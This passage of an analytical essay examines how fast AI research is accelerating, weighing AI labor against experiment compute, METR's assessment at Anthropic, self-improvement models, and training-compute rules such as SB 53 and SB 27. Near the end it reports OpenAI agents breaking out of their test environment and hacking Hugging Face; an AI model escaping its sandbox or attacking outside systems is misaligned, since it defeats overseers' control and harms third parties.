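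Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little. Its researchers could start thousands of experiments on Monday, but they would have time for only a few rounds of reviewing results and planning the next test. If that seems right, labor and time matter, and by the same reasoning the automated company should achieve much more than the normal one. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a labor exponent of 0.55, the slow company makes 5 percent of the normal company's progress, and the automated company makes 74 times the normal company's progress.

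However, the slow company's result is compatible with a tight compute bottleneck, where losing researchers slows progress drastically but adding more helps little. With σ = 0.71 and equally important inputs, the slow company makes about 2 percent of the normal company's progress, even less than before, but the automated company makes only five times the normal company's progress. The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that only compute matters, but predicting how much automation would help also requires knowing whether companies are now closer to having too few researchers or too little compute.

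Faster thinking also makes experiments seem slower, a disadvantage the table doesn't capture. A week-long training run feels like a year to researchers who think 50 times as fast. They can plan and study earlier results while they wait, but they can get the outcome sooner only by making the run smaller or using more chips.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provided better evidence than thought experiments. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

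METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
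| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure for all developers could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent improvement look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models also affect the estimate, which was about 1.7 before Anthropic's newest internal models were added, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

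METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

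Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to separate the effect of AI labor from that of experiment compute. Readers can see a good part of the evidence that progress sped up, but they have to trust METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure.

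There are reasons for some trust. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety research.

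### How much credit experiment compute deserves

METR's statement rules out training compute as a cause, but not experiment compute. Later in November, Tadepalli argued that experiment compute had probably produced much of the effect that METR credited to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company also gives them more chips.

He uses Greenblatt's equation from the section on spending, a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for R&D compute. His split follows in four steps:

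1. AI multiplies the useful labor of the company's researchers by K.
2. By the equation, the next chip adds progress in proportion to (labor ÷ compute)^0.55. If extra chips always cost the same, the company keeps buying until this ratio is back where it started, so it multiplies its R&D compute by K too.
3. Progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. In logarithms, labor contributes 55 percent of the increase and compute 45 percent.
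4. METR's 80 percent then divides into 44 percent for AI (0.8 × 0.55) and 36 percent for compute (0.8 × 0.45). Other causes keep the remaining 20 percent.

If progress doubled, AI's extra labor would contribute a factor of 1.36, the added compute 1.28, and other causes 1.15. K would be about 1.74.

Step 2 depends on the price of extra compute staying constant, and it probably doesn't. A company that wants chips quickly has to pay more for them or take them from training and serving customers. The same equation gives AI's share under other assumptions:

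| Each doubling of R&D compute multiplies the cost of the next unit by | AI's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 36% |
| 1.15 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 23% |
| 2 | 62% | 18% |

Tadepalli's main claim, that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, no longer holds if the cost of the next unit of compute rises by more than about 15 percent with each doubling. Anthropic's costs probably rose, since about half of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to expensive short-term commitments. His broader point still holds, because compute accounts for a considerable share of the acceleration in every row.

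Tadepalli anticipated this objection, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. He calculated that costs would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling for AI to account for 80 percent of the combined contribution of labor and compute. He also considered whether labor's exponent should be much larger than 0.55. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. AI companies appear to spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests that labor's exponent is below 0.55 and that compute should get even more credit.

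He infers the growth in compute from what a sensible company would do, but Anthropic's spending allows a rough check. On the old trend of fourfold growth a year, its R&D compute would have risen about 4.8-fold between an average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Tadepalli's split requires a rise of about 8.3-fold. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in that quarter went to R&D, its spending on R&D compute rose about 6.5-fold. Because short-term contracts are expensive, the amount of compute it bought rose less, perhaps 5.4-fold. Under Greenblatt's equation, the growth above trend would then explain about 8 percent of a doubling in progress, or about 20 percent without the price adjustment, rather than 36 percent. The calculation is crude because the fourfold trend covers all of Anthropic's compute, not just R&D, and the price adjustment is a guess.

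METR and Tadepalli may partly disagree about how to assign credit. Extra chips would have been much less useful to Anthropic without AI to write and run more experiments. Barlark quotes two researchers from Tadepalli's post, one who says they can "spam 10 ideas" and another who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute." Someone who credits AI with every gain it made possible would include the value of those extra experiments. But a researcher who no longer waits for code and still waits for chips would get more from additional experiment compute than before.

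### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If experiment compute didn't grow faster than before, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If only methods sped up, they had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Because the estimates are uncertain, she uses 2 to 3 times.
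2. Improving methods takes labor and experiment compute. If both are equally important and compute stays on its old path, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, labor may have to increase about tenfold.

If methods bring 54 percent of progress, as estimated in the previous section, doubling total progress through methods alone requires raising their contribution from 0.54 to 1.54. Methods must therefore improve about 2.9 times as fast, which is in line with her first step.

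Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that employees get ten days' work done in one day, as in Greenblatt's definition. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this speedup, because of the losses from working in parallel. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times when they use internal models. The agreement is suggestive, but people can easily overrate how much a tool helps them, especially if they count code instead of results.

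Cotra and Tadepalli differ on step 2. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion to AI's help, labor and compute would each have to rise only 2 to 3 times above trend to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast. So the same doubling is evidence of either an extraordinary increase in researchers' productivity or a large but much smaller one, depending on how much Anthropic increased its R&D compute, which it hasn't published.

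Direct measurements cover only small parts of a researcher's job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Four successive improvements of that size would compound to about tenfold. But the pilot covered a single task with a clear score, and it compared two models rather than AI help with no help.

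### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

A one-time doubling need not lead to continued acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when better AI improves research enough to sustain acceleration with no growth in staff or compute. A 1 percent gain in the efficiency of methods changes how hard the next discovery is and makes the AI that helps with research more capable. If these two effects together raise the rate of new improvement by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates by itself.

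Researchers estimate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes that research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a gain of 9 percent per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, while 15 percent multiplies it by 4. The loop therefore seemed too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though the researchers thought it was getting stronger and described the calculation as tentative. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the loop, because more capable AI would then add less to research.

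In October, Tadepalli reached a more balanced conclusion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and do each task with less compute. Taking over tasks matters because the tasks left to humans delay the rest. With his value of 0.61 for how easily tasks can substitute for each other, AI that can do half of all tasks could speed research up by at most a factor of 6, however little compute it used. At 80 percent of tasks, the limit is a factor of about 60. But if AI takes over more tasks without using less compute for each, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

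He then ran simulations with many plausible values for each number, and self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of them. The biggest uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

The 49 percent estimate leaves out the possible effect of compute bottlenecks. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute, and Tadepalli states that it can't show whether a lack of compute for experiments would stop the process. If near-frontier experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the true chance is lower. Davidson considered such bottlenecks in 2025 and put the chance of a very fast software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defined this as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training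 compute within a year without new hardware, a much more demanding outcome than the one Tadepalli simulated.

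## Consequences for forecasts and for rules based on training compute

How fast AI will improve depends on both how many new chips companies get and how they use them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model that covers both training runs and experiments. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

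In the model, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and methods improve according to this formula:

rate of improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × E^λ

This model uses the production function from the previous section, with experiment compute, E, in place of research effort. When experiment compute grows steadily, its effect and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas balance within months. The efficiency of methods then grows as E^r, where r = λ ÷ (1 − φ). Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. At that value, a company that quadruples its experiment compute every year makes its methods about 3.7 times as efficient every year. Slower growth in chips therefore leads to both smaller training runs and slower progress in methods.

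The researchers estimated how the time horizon responds to effective compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted the 30 results fairly well, and it implies that multiplying training compute by ten multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

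### Three uses for ten times the capacity

Suppose a company splits its R&D compute equally between its largest training run and experiments, and its capacity grows tenfold. The time-horizon figures are derived from the model and compare this company with one that got no new chips.

| | All new compute goes to the largest run | All new compute goes to experiments | Both grow together |
|---|---|---|---|
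| Size of the largest run | 19× | Unchanged | 10× |
| Experiment compute | Unchanged | 19× | 10× |
| Full-size experiments it can afford | Falls from 1 to 0.05 | Rises from 1 to 19 | Stays at 1 |
| Time horizon, if research needs only compute | 3.8× | 3.6× | 7.7× |
| Time horizon, if labor matters too but doesn't grow | 3.8× | 1.5× | 3.9× |
| Major releases | Rarer | More frequent | About as frequent |
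| Lag of smaller companies | Longer, unless they can train on the large model's output | Depends on how long methods stay secret | About the same if their compute grows as fast |

The two rows for the time horizon differ because of the disagreement in the previous section about what limits research. In the first row, compute alone limits research, so experiments and larger runs are worth about the same, and growing both is twice as good as growing either alone. The second row uses an estimate, also cited by Whitfill and colleagues, that labor supplies about two thirds of research effort. Under that estimate, extra experiments add little unless the company also gets more researchers, human or AI, and nearly all the gain comes from the larger run.

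The starting split also matters. If the company starts with a tenth of its R&D compute in the largest run, roughly OpenAI's share for final runs in 2024, giving that run all the new compute makes it 91 times as large. With compute as the only input, the time horizon rises 7.8-fold, about as much as when both uses grow together. But the run would be far larger than those on which the company had tested its methods.

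In the first case, the largest run takes 95 percent of R&D compute instead of half, so a company that trains one such model a year has little left for anything else. Between large runs, it might train smaller models on the large one's output. In the second case, a run of unchanged size takes only 5 percent. The company can repeat it whenever its methods have improved enough, and outsiders would see better models without growth in training compute. Smaller companies would have enough compute for runs of that size too, so they would mainly be waiting for the methods to leak.

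Recent models don't all fit one case. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with several runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the second case, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run yet. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic's reliance on smaller runs was temporary.

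Data centers also limit the first case. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grows faster than that for several years, runs will have to last longer, use chips more efficiently or span several sites.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues assume the third case in their main forecast, where compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in total R&D compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

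According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a slowdown is likely once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, which could happen within a few years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon would double about every nine months instead of every seven. If its compute only doubled every year, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

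The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, the researchers forecast that AI agents will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. If the agents have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

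A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If growth halves at the end of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at the end of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that it would have reached at the end of 2031 arrives three years late.

When the researchers added human labor to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The results changed much more when they assumed diminishing returns from larger runs. A time horizon of one week then came seven years late instead of two.

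The most important assumption is that AI labor can't speed up research. Because experiment compute is the only input, the model rules out a software-only singularity (also called a software intelligence explosion). Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their forecast to hold only until such a process begins. The long delays they forecast are therefore not evidence that it won't happen.

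Even a modest contribution from AI labor shortens the delays. If compute grows half as fast but AI makes methods improve twice as fast as the model predicts, the time horizon would grow at 74 percent of its old rate instead of 50 percent, and would double in a little over nine months. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI labor has begun to make such a contribution, although Tadepalli credits much of the acceleration to added experiment compute.

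The forecast will be difficult to check. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the original METR tests have become too easy to measure the best models' time horizon at 50 percent reliability.

### Companies with little compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can still compete. These companies can copy the leaders' methods, train on the output of the leaders' models, or look for better methods of their own, which is the only one of the three that could put them ahead.

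Epoch AI concludes that companies with little compute are probably slower at finding new methods, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed transformer-based language models and reasoning models. A small company can't test many ideas at large scale, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at that scale. Leading companies can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. Still, scarce compute may push a company to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek developed several that other companies noticed. A small company can also take more risks, because a failed run costs it less.

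Copying takes less compute because the follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its reasoning model R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

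However, followers still have to work out which details matter and then train a model, while the leaders keep advancing. The leaders can also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiment compute than on final runs, so copying doesn't seem to have removed their need to experiment.

Training on a stronger model's output probably helps followers most, but it doesn't transfer all abilities equally well. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, scored 94 percent on a mathematics test and 62 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 97 and 72 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this kind of training can make up for a several-fold gap in compute, but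 not a tenfold one.

We can roughly convert this into time by assuming that effective compute at the frontier grows 27-fold a year (4.5-fold from larger runs and sixfold from better methods) and that a follower with a tenth of the compute keeps pace with this growth.

| Follower's position | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Same methods as the leader | 8 |
| Learns each method six months late | 12 |
| Also trains on the leader's output, tripling its efficiency | 8 |

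A company can therefore stay a fairly constant time behind without closing the gap in compute. Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag for models with published parameters. The lag could grow if leaders keep their best models to themselves, or use their extra chips to run many more AI researchers. It could shrink if Chinese companies, which export controls now restrict, get more chips.

### Why rules on single runs miss experiments

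Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets one of 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends such thresholds as a first filter, after which regulators evaluate the models above the threshold and choose safeguards based on the results.

The definition in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by treating reinforcement learning as a separate project. But the definition doesn't mention experiments, abandoned runs or the training of a larger model whose output the developer used. A company that uses 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments and then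 trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ stays below the threshold. Another company that copies published methods and trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds it, despite using about a seventh as much compute in total.

Even a strict limit on the size of single training runs would leave much of AI progress unaffected. If the largest run stopped growing while experiment compute kept growing as before, the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model would still grow at about half its old rate. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that better methods account for 60 to 80 percent of progress, which implies an even smaller slowdown. Methods that work best in very large runs would contribute less under such a limit, so both estimates of the remaining progress may be too high.

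A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise such thresholds or deal with a large number of models. But the compute needed for a given capability is falling, so models just below a fixed threshold can do more each year, which is a reason to lower thresholds.

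Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) addresses this by combining a low compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. Its proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies affected. The spending test partly accounts for experiments, but a company that spends billions on them would be exempt if none of its models was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

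At the rates of progress discussed earlier, methods become ten times as efficient in about 15 to 25 months, so lowering the threshold tenfold would keep it effective for only about that much longer. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Its size test also exempts small developers, although the legislature warns in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

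Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued for the lower threshold again in December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for a gap in California's rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state found that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. A lower FLOP threshold might not have made the incident reportable, because SB 53 also defines which harms developers must report. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury.

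Falling compute requirements also weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which countries would publish better training methods because they could monitor every cluster big enough to use them. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed to a sixth, the cluster would take about 48 days. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that matching it with newer methods would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

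Companies could limit pretraining loss instead of FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit not to go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would account for better pretraining methods. But Kaplan points out, among other drawbacks, that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The limit would also leave small experiments unrestricted, so a company could collect better methods while it waits and use them once it is allowed to train a stronger model.

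### Limiting the share of compute used for R&D

Dean and Larsen propose measuring and limiting all the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, experiments included. It then matters less whether progress comes mainly from large runs or from small ones. Their proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code and data it used.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job by whether it improves capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
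3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one example, a limit cuts the share of all compute used for capabilities R&D from 66 percent to 20 percent, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51 percent.

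SB 27, a bill that California state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would write a similar limit into law. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI R&D, and training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research would all count toward the limit. They would also have to wait a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate R&D. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that they would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their compute.

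Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it because he thinks AI may soon automate its own development, but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor implementation to do so. He reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because of its limits on shares of compute. Another new bill, AB 1, would keep SB 53's approach but lower its threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

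A limit on the share of compute a company can use for R&D has less effect when its total compute grows quickly. Lowering that share from 66 to 20 percent cuts R&D compute to 30 percent of its previous amount. If the company quadruples its total compute every year, R&D compute returns to its previous amount in about ten months and then grows as fast as before. The limit also gives the company a reason to buy more chips for customers, because every four chips it adds outside R&D allow it to add one for R&D. To slow growth for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount of R&D compute.

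The limit also becomes less effective as the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. Even if the company got no new chips and the limit slowed the improvement in methods to threefold a year, a training run with 30 percent of the old compute would match the old run's performance after about 13 months.

How much the limit slows research at first depends on how well labor can replace compute. In the production function from the previous section, with labor and compute weighted equally, cutting compute to 30 percent reduces research effort to 61 percent if the two are good substitutes (σ = 2.58) and to 51 percent if they are complements (σ = 0.71). If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, effort falls to 30 percent.

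Classifying jobs is harder than counting them. Dean and Larsen put any work that improves capabilities in the limited category, even if it also makes models safer. That rule leaves fewer loopholes, but it could discourage useful safety research. Some customer requests are also hard to classify because companies have promised not to keep the transcripts, so an auditor can't check what the chips handling them were doing.

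A company could also move experiments to chips that its reports don't cover, or describe capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that such mislabeling can happen without deliberate deception once staff have a reason to prefer one label. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company limited to 20 percent for R&D could be using 26 percent, almost a third more than the rules allow.
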